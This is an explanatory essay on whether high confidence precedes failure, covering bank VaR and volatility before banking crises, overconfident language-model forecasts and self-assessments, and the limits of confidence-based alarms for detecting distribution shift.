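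Exceptions more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* (Buttle, 2026). In late August, *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020* (Buttle, 2026) had already reported a surge in equity VaR, led by Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan. Equity VaR leaves out interest rates and other markets, so it is not a complete measure of the banks' confidence. Still, this is the clearest recent case of exceptions rising when an important part of measured risk was high.

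VaR was low before March 2020 and probably before late 2021. It was rising before the 2007 crisis and was partly at a six-year high before the exceptions of late 2026. A proper test of whether low VaR precedes large losses would also include calm periods that weren't followed by such losses.

### Two centuries of volatility

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, ran such a test on stock-market volatility and banking crises instead of VaR and trading losses. Their data cover 60 countries for up to 211 years (1800 to 2010), or about 3,700 country-years, most without a crisis. A banking crisis here means the closure, merger or public takeover of financial institutions, or large-scale government help for an important one.

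For each country and year, they measured volatility as the standard deviation of 12 monthly stock returns after inflation. What counts as calm differs between countries and centuries, so they split volatility into a slow-moving trend, τ, and the deviation from it. The trend is the series that minimises

Σ (σₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum keeps the trend close to actual volatility, and the second penalises bends in the trend. With λ set at 5,000, the trend is very smooth. Danielsson and colleagues calculated each year's trend using only data up to that year, so the measure uses no hindsight. If the trend is 15% and volatility is 12%, "low volatility" is −3 and "high volatility" is 0.

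They then related the chance that a crisis would begin in a given year to the averages of low and high volatility over the previous five years. The regression controlled for income, inflation, public debt, political institutions, past crises, and differences between regions and decades. With these controls, low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. When the five-year average was one percentage point further below trend, the annual chance of a crisis rose by 1.01 percentage points, an increase of roughly a third on the cross-country average of about 2.9%.

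The effect depended on how long the calm lasted. The same one-point shortfall added 0.64 points to the chance of a crisis when averaged over one year, 0.68 over two, 1.01 over five and 0.84 over ten. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that people need several years of calm to change their expectations, but that after a very long calm, low volatility seems normal and no longer encourages them to take extra risk.

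Low volatility had an AUROC of 0.76 as a warning signal (95% interval 0.72 to 0.80). On data from an earlier study that used credit growth to predict crises, low volatility alone scored 0.80, and low volatility and credit growth together scored 0.85. The signal also kept some predictive power when the researchers fitted the model to data up to 1980 and forecast each later year in turn.

This is the best evidence in finance for the third and boldest claim, that high confidence predicts failure. An AUROC of 0.76 is far better than guessing, and the calculation includes the calm periods that did not end in a crisis. But crises are rare, so most alarms would be false. One threshold consistent with that AUROC would catch 69% of crises and raise a false alarm in 31% of other years. Since crises start in 2.9% of years, a crisis would begin in only about 6% of the years with an alarm.

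The AUROC of 0.76 may also overstate how well low volatility predicts crises. When Danielsson and colleagues dropped the controls for region and decade from the main regression, low volatility still had a significant effect, but a measure of the regression's fit fell from 0.106 to 0.029. Much of the fit therefore came from knowing which regions and decades had many crises. If the AUROC calculation included those controls, they account for part of the score.

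### How calm could cause a crisis

The economist Hyman Minsky argued in 1977 that "stability is destabilizing". When people see little financial risk, they take more of it, which can lead to a crisis. In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov modeled a related idea mathematically and called it the volatility paradox. In their model, low volatility can make the financial system more likely to break down, because it encourages the borrowing that makes the system fragile.

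In *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises*, a shorter account of the research, Danielsson and colleagues describe how low volatility can lead to a crisis. When volatility falls below what people have come to expect, they become optimistic. Banks then lend more, and to worse borrowers. Volatility jumps only after defaults have mounted and a crisis has begun.

If a bank limits its VaR to a fixed sum, the position it may hold grows as measured risk falls, even if nobody at the bank feels optimistic. In the example of 60 quiet days, VaR fell from 2.33% to 0.99% of the position, so the same limit would permit a position 2.35 times as large, and the 3% loss would be 2.35 times as large in dollars.

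Danielsson and colleagues found that in 37 countries since the 1960s, credit rose further above its trend after long periods of low volatility. In 31 countries since the 1980s, the ratio of financial firms' assets to their equity also rose further above its trend after such periods, even after allowing for the amount of credit. The second result is based on only 118 observations.

Equity swaps at the six largest US banks reached a face value of $4 trillion in September 2025, after a summer with few trading losses, as Global Trading reported in *Equity, FX swaps at US banks surged to record high in Q3*. This looks similar to the earlier cases on the surface, but calm cannot be the whole reason for the growth, because banks also added to these positions during that spring's turmoil.

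The historical evidence that low volatility causes crises is suggestive at best. Low interest rates, for instance, could both calm markets and encourage lending. Danielsson and colleagues added interest rates to the regression to check for this, and low volatility still predicted crises. It also did when they added the credit gap, the amount by which lending exceeds its trend, and its estimated effect grew. That increase is slightly awkward for the theory, because controlling for lending should weaken the effect if calm causes crises mainly through excess lending. The credit data cover fewer countries and years, which may explain the increase, or calm may work mostly through other channels, such as loan quality.

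### Years before, not days before

A bank cannot use a five-year warning to decide when to act. The yearly data also cannot show whether volatility was unusually low in the final weeks before a crisis. In June 2014 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that low volatility might be encouraging people to take risks. No US banking crisis followed in the next five years. A bank that had cut its trading in response would have given up years of profit, and the crash that eventually came, in March 2020, began with the COVID-19 pandemic.

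The relation also varies between places and periods. Low volatility did not predict crises before 1914, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. Danielsson and colleagues also found no relation in 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006, whether they used their own list of crises or another one, though there were few crises to study. In emerging economies, unusually high volatility also predicted crises. Even in the full sample, they could not rule out that high volatility matters as much as low volatility.

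The 259 crises in the database are not independent either. For example, the one that began in 2007 struck 15 of the countries studied. Danielsson and colleagues therefore grouped the crises for which they had the necessary data into 48 episodes and averaged the deviation of volatility from trend over the five years before each. Across the episodes, volatility was on average 0.53 percentage points below trend (p = 0.048), which they present as support for their main result.

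The individual figures are less persuasive. Volatility was below trend before 27 of the 48 episodes and above it before the other 21, a split that could easily arise by chance. Six episodes account for the negative mean: three in Argentina and one each in Peru, Mexico and Indonesia, all between 1989 and 2001. Without them, the mean is +0.18. Argentina and Peru had gone through hyperinflation around 1990, which probably raised the trend so far that later years looked calm by comparison.

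The main regression does not depend on those six. It compares crisis years with ordinary ones. The estimated effect is more than twice as large in developed countries as in emerging ones, and it holds when the largest international crises are excluded. Long calm periods probably do make banking crises somewhat more likely in modern economies with large stock markets, but a risk manager can infer very little about the next day from a record-low VaR.

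## Language-model forecasters at turning points

Language models, which people now use as forecasters, have trouble when a quantity has been growing faster and faster and then stops. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models often forecast such series worse than weaker ones.

The study tested 29 models from seven companies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.1. The weakest was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the strongest was Claude Opus 4.6, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard benchmarks.

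### Scoring a range of outcomes

For each future quantity, a model gave five quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile, or p10, 10% of the time, and below p90 90% of the time. Pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a quantile at level τ, with forecast q and outcome y, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

The penalty for a p90 forecast is 0.9 for each unit the outcome lands above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome lands below it. The best forecast is therefore the true 90th percentile. Raising it by one unit adds 0.1 to the penalty in 90% of cases and subtracts 0.9 in the other 10%, so the average penalty doesn't fall.

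The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole forecast. If F(z) is the probability the model gives to an outcome of z or less, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

where 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. For any one z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold, and it also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. Lower is better, and neither score has an upper limit. If the outcome is 100 cases, a p90 of 1,000 costs 90 and a p90 of 100,000 costs 9,990.

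### From a strategy game to measles

The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers froze each game at turn 60, gave the models a written report on it, and asked them to predict things such as a civilisation's treasury or territory 30 to 210 turns later. The games were newly generated, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

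More capable models tended to forecast better at 30 turns, where the rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was +0.67. At 210 turns they tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation was negative for all four quantities that often fall (treasury, territory, population and number of cities) and positive for the two that seldom fall. Only the treasury result was significant on its own. The combined correlation for territory, population and number of cities was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

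To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw 60 days of rising, unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62. In a control with linear growth and a similar sudden drop, it was +0.61, and when the drop was permanent, it was +0.70. Stronger models were therefore at a disadvantage only when growth had been accelerating before the break in the trend.

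The same reversal appeared in real data:

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1,339 state-seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
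| US influenza, 50 regional seasons | All horizons combined | +0.14 |

The researchers chose the first three sets because they knew the growth had ended, so those sets can't show how often stronger models would do worse in ordinary use. For measles, they used every season from 1928 to 1962 that had adequate data and a peak of at least 50 cases. Influenza showed no reversal, which they attribute to its milder growth.

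Another experiment compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, on 100 simulated epidemics. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of series for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. This happened in none of the matching series with linear growth. Post-training includes several steps, and the experiment cannot show which of them increased the error.

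### How a wider range can be overconfident

Stronger models recognised the accelerating growth and extended it further than weaker models did. Their 90th-percentile forecasts rose with the trend, while their 10th-percentile forecasts stayed roughly where weaker models put them. When the growth stopped, the stronger models' 90th-percentile forecasts were far above the outcome, which accounts for most of their extra loss.

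At the longest horizon in the game, the distance from p10 to p90 grew with capability (a correlation of +0.73). Stronger models were therefore less confident by the usual measure, and these forecasts were not overconfident in the sense of being too narrow. On average across models, only 61% of outcomes fell below p90. Stronger models were better calibrated at p90, with a share closer to the intended 90%.

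The models were overconfident that the trend would last. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a June paper describing the game benchmark, reports that about half of treasury outcomes at the longest horizons fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile (p10), although the forecasts in effect gave a 90% chance that the treasury would stay above that level. But Merrill and colleagues found no relation between capability and the share of outcomes below p10, so stronger models were no more overconfident about a collapse than weaker ones. Stronger models lost more when a collapse came because they had extended the trend further.

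Merrill and colleagues suggest that a high p90 helps when growth continues, which is rare, and hurts otherwise. Their measles figures fit this poorly. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes were below the average model's p90 and only 10% below its median, so most forecasts were too low. The poor scores must come from a minority of enormous overshoots. Several models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three versions of Mistral Large averaged about 400. Without those three, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be chance. The measles data are therefore better evidence of occasional wild extrapolation than of forecasts that are usually worse.

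### Why yes-or-no questions hide the effect

Most benchmarks for language-model forecasters ask yes-or-no questions, and stronger models did better on such questions. Merrill and colleagues took the game forecasts for the four quantities that often fall and converted them into answers to questions such as "Will the treasury exceed the typical level?" Forecast quality correlated with model capability at +0.50 when scored on these answers, but at −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

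A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of epidemics reach 5,000 cases and the other 60% fall to 100. The weaker model gives a 20% chance of 5,000 cases and an 80% chance of 100. The stronger model correctly gives a 40% chance of continued growth, but predicts that this growth would reach 100,000 cases.

| Average score (lower is better) | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
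| Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases?" | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| CRPS, in cases | 1,372 | 16,376 |

The stronger model scores better on the yes-or-no question because 5,000 and 100,000 both count as "more than 1,000". Its CRPS is 12 times worse because CRPS also depends on how far above 1,000 the forecast goes.

Which score matters more depends on the decision. A hospital that will open an extra ward if cases pass 1,000 should prefer the stronger model, while a government that buys medicine in proportion to the forecast should prefer the weaker one. Merrill and colleagues sensibly recommend that benchmarks report both kinds of score.

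### Context and reasoning

In most of these tests, the models received only a list of numbers. Naming the country and the start date of the COVID-19 data changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city also removed the reversal for house prices. The models may have memorized the outcomes, since both episodes are well documented.

Hyperinflations are well documented too, yet naming them made no difference to the forecasts. When asked directly about the 12 episodes, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. A general hint that the trend might not continue did not help with hyperinflation or COVID-19 either.

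The evidence so far suggests that limited reasoning does not explain the failures, although most tests outside the game set reasoning to its lowest level. In the game, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned by default, compared with −0.42 for all models, though 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion. Extended reasoning also barely changed the long-range measles scores of three strong models.

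### A retest on newer models

In November 2026 the same group published a larger version of the benchmark. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. The group replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point to compare forecasts with the full spread of possible outcomes rather than a single result.

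In the new test, stronger models forecast quantities better at every horizon, with an overall correlation of +0.59. The test's limit of 150 turns ahead does not explain the change, because the correlation in the earlier study was already −0.36 at that horizon.

The choice of questions may explain more. The new set left out the treasury, which had shown the strongest reversal. Only 60 of its 300 questions were about scores, population, cities or territory. Most of the rest were about running totals, such as technologies discovered or cities captured, which seldom or never fall. The retest is therefore good evidence against a general rule that stronger models make worse long-range forecasts, but much weaker evidence about quantities that grow quickly and then collapse.

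In the new games, the models erred mainly by expecting too little growth. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the forecast 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. Ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. A simple baseline that added the average change in other games to the current value beat every model by a wide margin. Because the forecasts were so low, raising their upper quantiles would usually improve them.

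Lee and colleagues also tested models on simulated epidemics, this time giving them a description of the disease and its transmission rate. Stronger models again did better, with a correlation of +0.75, although the test had only eight questions. Together with the COVID-19 result, this suggests that the reversal on epidemics depends heavily on hiding what the numbers mean. The researchers also report that the measles test involved selection, because they used each complete season to choose a starting point before its peak, which nobody could do in a live forecast.

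### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Language models also give probabilities for their own success, and these can rise without good reason. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches. One side must lose, so the two sides' stated chances should average 50%.

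The debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning, including the side that lost.

Each model gave its estimate before reading its opponent's latest speech, so it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. This might explain why confidence was high, but it cannot easily explain why confidence rose, because the relative imbalance shrank during the debate, from one speech against none to three against two.

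Differences in skill don't explain the rise either, because average confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Human debaters are overconfident too, with an average confidence of 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. All ten models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

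This is a clear case of confidence rising before a failure, but the rise would make a poor warning because every debate also has a winner, and average confidence rose across both sides.

### Confidence during a task

Coding agents, which work through a programming task in many steps, show a different pattern. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success at three points during the work and again after seeing the finished code.

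| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate at 25% of the work | At 50% | At 75% | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, but by about the same amount on tasks they completed successfully as on tasks they failed. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more on the successes. This drop brought the average estimate closer to the true success rate, or below it in Claude's case, but didn't distinguish the attempts that were likely to fail.

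Confidence jumped once the code was finished. The copy of the model that made the final estimate saw the code but not the work that led to it, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made it too optimistic. Asking it to look for bugs first lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so the search made the model more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

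Confidence that a whole chain of reasoning is sound should fall as steps accumulate. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that models instead tended to repeat their confidence in the latest step. In four models, stated confidence in the whole chain separated steps before an error from those after it with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, little better than guessing.

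A model's confidence can also rise steadily as it reasons towards a wrong answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, assigned to its eventual answer as it worked through mathematical questions about images. The probability rose at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Expressions of doubt do not reliably lower confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning included six expressions of doubt before it reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

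The models' internal activity does contain some information about errors. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into the material that five models were reasoning about. A simple classifier trained on this activity detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, while the models' stated confidence was of little use. But the classifier could not predict whether an error would reach the final answer, which is what a user needs to know.

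The probabilities a model gives to each word it writes may be more useful than the confidence it states. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) judges answers only by how these probabilities change over a chain of reasoning and argues that this pattern reveals whether the final answer is right.

However, a simple average of word probabilities can hide a mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a transformer language model can confidently copy some string of digits however long it gets, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while its average confidence in the correct digits stays almost as high. For example, a model that reliably copies 1,000 zeros may also write 1,000 zeros when the last digit should be a one. Only one digit in 1,000 is wrong,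 so the error barely lowers the average.

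## What confidence scores can and cannot detect

Confidence scores are available as soon as a model makes its predictions, whereas outcomes can take years to arrive. A fall in confidence can therefore warn of a fall in accuracy before the outcomes are known. For some kinds of change, confidence almost always falls when accuracy does, but for others, no alarm based on confidence scores can do better than chance.

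### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A perfectly calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so you could know its accuracy without waiting for outcomes. But calibration usually gets worse when the inputs shift. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested 12 image classifiers on six collections that differ from ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, including sketches and video frames. Accuracy on these was 23 percentage points lower on average, and average confidence differed from actual accuracy by 9.2 points on average.

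They got better estimates from the difference of confidences, or DoC, which works as follows:

1. Measure accuracy and average confidence on familiar, labelled images that the classifier did not train on.
2. Measure average confidence on the new images, which need no labels.
3. Subtract the fall in average confidence from the familiar accuracy.

Suppose a classifier has 88% accuracy and 90% average confidence on familiar images, but 70% average confidence on new ones. Subtracting the 20-point drop in confidence from the original accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 68% on the new images. This estimate corrects for the classifier's 2-point overconfidence on familiar images, but it assumes that accuracy and confidence fall by the same number of points.

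Accuracy usually falls further than confidence, as it did on the degraded photographs. Guillory and colleagues therefore used artificially degraded images with known labels to measure how much accuracy falls for each point that confidence falls. If that rate is 1.9, a 20-point fall in confidence implies a 38-point fall in accuracy, and the estimate becomes 50%. This version assumes that the rate is the same for the real shift as for the artificial ones.

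The simple version had an average error of 7.2 points, and the fitted version had 5.0, which is 46% lower than the error of average confidence. The study also tested several standard measures of the distance between old and new images. One matched DoC on new kinds of artificial degradation, but none beat average confidence on the natural shifts.

On ImageNet-A, the collection of misclassified photographs, DoC's estimates were off by an average of 39 points. DoC also helped less with some classifiers trained on degraded images, probably because their behaviour on further degraded images was a poor guide to their behaviour under other shifts.

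### Counting confident predictions

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence or ATC, has two steps:

1. On familiar labelled data, find the threshold t for which the share of predictions with confidence above t equals the accuracy.
2. On the new data, take the share of predictions above the same t as the estimated accuracy.

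If a classifier is right on 88% of familiar images, t is the confidence threshold that 88% of its predictions on those images exceed. If only 70% of its predictions on new images exceed t, its estimated accuracy on the new images is 70%.

The individual scores don't need to be calibrated, because the estimate is exact whenever the number of wrong predictions above t equals the number of correct predictions below it. Step 1 makes these numbers equal on the familiar data, and the method assumes that they stay equal after the shift.

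The table shows the average error of each estimate, in percentage points, after temperature scaling. DoC here is the simple version.

| New data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, degraded images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

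ATC was the most accurate in every row, but none of the methods worked well on new subtypes of a known class. For example, a network might learn "bear" from brown bears and then be tested on polar bears.

Garg and colleagues also worked out when ATC fails for a very simple classifier that uses one genuinely predictive feature and one that is merely correlated with the right answer. ATC correctly estimates the drop in accuracy when that correlation weakens, but it overestimates accuracy when the genuine feature weakens because its values are less spread out.

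Sanderink tested all three methods again in 2026, on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 95 sets of 10,000 degraded images. The average error in estimating accuracy was 6.1 points for ATC, 17.7 for DoC and 22.6 for average confidence, but all three had an AUROC of 0.998 for separating the sets with low accuracy from the rest. An alarm only has to rank the sets correctly, so average confidence can be an excellent alarm for degraded images even when it greatly overestimates accuracy. Simple DoC subtracts the same constant from every set's average confidence, so it ranks the sets in the same order and works equally well as an alarm.

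### Two explanations for the same applications

In all these successes, the images changed but the correct answers did not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without outcomes commonly assume that any shift is a covariate shift. A small example shows why this assumption matters.

In the earlier lending example, heavily indebted applicants made up 10% of the total and defaulted 20% of the time, while the others defaulted 5% of the time. The lender's model predicts that everyone will repay, with 80% confidence for heavily indebted applicants and 95% for the rest. If the heavily indebted share rises to 15%, average confidence falls from 93.5% to 92.75%.

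Under covariate shift, each group defaults as often as before. The default rate is 7.25%, and the model's accuracy is 92.75%, which exactly equals its average confidence.

Under label shift, the lender has attracted more future defaulters, but defaulters and repayers each have the same characteristics as before. In the old data, 30.8% of defaulters and 8.6% of repayers were heavily indebted. For the share of heavily indebted applicants to reach 15% overall, defaulters must make up 29% of applicants. Accuracy is then 71%, even though the application forms and confidence scores are the same as under covariate shift.

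Garg and colleagues proved more generally that old data with outcomes and new data without them determine a classifier's accuracy only if the analyst's assumptions leave exactly one possible P(Y | X) for the new data. In an example much like the lender's, they showed that any method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift. More data without outcomes would not help. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also points out that guarantees for a model's performance on new data often depend on whether a single classifier could fit both the old and the new outcomes, which generally can't be estimated without the new outcomes.

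### A limit on every confidence alarm

An alarm has an easier job than an estimate of accuracy, since it only has to indicate that something has changed. But it is subject to a limit of its own, which follows from a short argument:

1. A fixed model computes each confidence score from the inputs alone.
2. An alarm that uses only these scores therefore also depends on the inputs alone, whether it tracks their average, their spread or the single lowest score.
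3. If the joint distribution of the inputs is the same before and after a change, the alarm is equally likely to sound before and after it.
4. The alarm's detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

In a pure concept shift, the inputs do not change, so an alarm based on confidence scores cannot detect the shift, whether it looks for unusually high or unusually low confidence and however many predictions it covers. A peak in confidence before such a shift therefore cannot be a warning of it.

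Most changes do affect the inputs somewhat. The total variation distance, δ, measures how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one event. "The alarm sounds" is one such event, so

P(alarm after the change) − P(alarm before it) ≤ δ.

The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the alarm will detect at most 15% of changes.

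Here δ refers to all the inputs the alarm covers together, so a small change in each can add up. In the lender's example, δ is only 0.05 for a single applicant. But if applicants are independent, an alarm that sounds when at least 124 of 1,000 get the lower confidence score would sound about 1% of the time before the change and about 99% of the time after it, so δ for all 1,000 together must be at least 0.98. This alarm reliably detects that the mix of applicants has changed, but it cannot distinguish a default rate of 7.25% from one of 29%.

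The word "joint" in the third step also matters because, in a market crisis, each share's inputs might keep their usual distribution while the shares start to move together. Average confidence might then stay about the same, but an alarm based on the spread of the scores could still detect the change.

The underlying idea is older than this bound. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2014) distinguished covariate shift (virtual drift) from concept shift (real drift), which usually can't be detected without outcomes. *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) analysed how drift relates to a model's errors. Sanderink credits this literature and does not present the impossibility as new. The 2026 paper states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share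 of unchanged periods with no alarm. With equal numbers of changed and unchanged periods, balanced accuracy is at most (1 + δ)/2.

The bound also covers disagreement between fixed models and any measure of drift in the inputs, because both depend only on the inputs. It does not cover information from outside the inputs, such as news that a large local employer has closed. It also does not fully apply to a model that engineers keep refitting on recent outcomes, because those outcomes can change the model's confidence on the same input.

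### Changed pictures and changed labels

Sanderink's main tests used predicted error as the score instead of confidence. A second model predicts from each input how wrong the first model will be. The same bound applies because this score also depends only on the inputs.

Of the 95 sets of degraded images, Sanderink counted 78 as broken, meaning their log loss was more than twice that of the clean images. The average predicted error identified these sets very well, with an AUROC of 0.955.

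Sanderink then kept the 10,000 clean images and shuffled their labels at random 95 times. Log loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but the AUROC was exactly 0.500. The seven other methods tested, including average confidence, DoC and ATC, also scored 0.500.

The second result was inevitable because the images, and therefore the scores, never changed. It illustrates the argument clearly but adds no evidence for it. Shuffling labels at random is also far more drastic than a real concept shift. How often real shifts resemble it is an empirical question whose answer cannot be derived from the theorem.

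### The stock ranker that failed in 2024

*When Alpha Breaks* (Sanderink, 2026) provides a more realistic test, using a model that ranks up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected returns over the next 20, 60 and 90 trading days. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where zero means no relation.

| Horizon | 2016 to 2023 | January 2024 to February 2025 |
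|---|---|---|
| 20 trading days | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 60 trading days | 0.160 | −0.005 |
| 90 trading days | 0.192 | −0.021 |

The rankings had never been very accurate, which is normal for forecasts of share prices, but after 2023 they had almost no value. Sanderink attributes this to a rally in AI stocks that changed which shares did well.

Several possible warning signs did not reveal the failure. The predicted error for individual stocks tracked actual errors more closely than before, with the correlation rising from 0.142 to 0.192. It could still identify the riskier predictions on a given day, but it did not show that the ranking as a whole had stopped working. The model also continued to rely on much the same inputs.

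A fund that judged the model by its returns would also have missed the problem and concluded that the model was doing better than ever. A simulated portfolio that bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest made money in 12 of the 14 months. It held only the extremes of the ranking, and the same rally that upset the overall order produced some very large gains, including 64% in one month.

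Sanderink calls the failure silent because volatility did not signal it, even though measured volatility was high. By the paper's figures, from March to July 2024 the VIX averaged the 95th percentile of its values over the preceding year. But it averaged the 97th percentile in the first half of 2023, when the ranker did well, so a high VIX did not distinguish failure from success.

Over the 1,865 trading days from December 2016 to May 2024, the average predicted error across all stocks had an AUROC of about 0.55 for identifying days on which the ranking would fail. Versions of average confidence, DoC and ATC adapted to stocks scored between 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

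In the last 84 of those days, the average predicted error scored 0.750. Sanderink suggests that the inputs were also shifting then, which would make the failure partly visible. But for a related target based on completed predictions, the same signal scored only 0.427 over the same days. Because there are so few days and the 20-day returns overlap, either figure could easily be due to chance.

### Alarms that use outcomes

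Sanderink's alternative tracks how accurate the ranker's past predictions were. It relies mainly on a running average of the correlation between predicted and actual rankings, using predictions whose 20-day periods have ended. These tests have different targets, so the table lists those too.

| Signal | What it had to identify | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted error | Days on which the new ranking would fail | 0.55 |
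| Monitor of realised accuracy | Days on which the new ranking would fail | 0.523 |
| VIX | Whether completed rankings had worked | 0.449 |
| Average predicted error | Whether completed rankings had worked | 0.526 |
| Monitor of realised accuracy | Whether completed rankings had worked | 0.721 |
| Monitor using partial outcomes | Lasting breakdowns in accuracy | 0.796 |

Much of the monitor's 0.721 comes from persistence, so it overstates the advantage of using outcomes. The quality of completed rankings changes slowly, with a day-to-day correlation of 0.87, and the monitor is largely a running average of that quality. It did no better than the average predicted error at identifying days when the new ranking would fail. The monitor is therefore more useful for establishing that the model has been failing than for predicting whether today's ranking will fail.

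The monitor based on partial outcomes reduces the delay by comparing each 20-day ranking with returns over the first five days. It feeds the result into a cumulative-sum alarm, which adds up small shortfalls and triggers when the total reaches a limit. Its AUROC is 0.796 (95% interval 0.747 to 0.841), compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waits the full 20 days.

Before 2024, 21 breakdowns occurred without above-average drift in the inputs. The faster monitor detected ten of these and the slower one five. When both detected a breakdown, the faster one typically did so 25 trading days earlier. This is the most useful of Sanderink's results for anyone running such a model, though the faster monitor still missed more than half of these breakdowns.

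Knowing the outcomes does not guarantee that a change will be detected. Hinder and colleagues found that many detectors based on a model's errors missed real changes and raised false alarms. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) gives two reasons. If a model is too simple to capture a change, its errors may stay the same. Errors can also rise because the mix of classes has changed, even though the relation between inputs and outcomes has not.

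Real drift and errors are more closely linked for flexible models. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) proves that if a family of models can approximate any continuous function and is scored by squared error, real drift occurs exactly when the best model in the family changes. This result does not necessarily apply to the model a bank uses and has to monitor, which may not be the best in its family.

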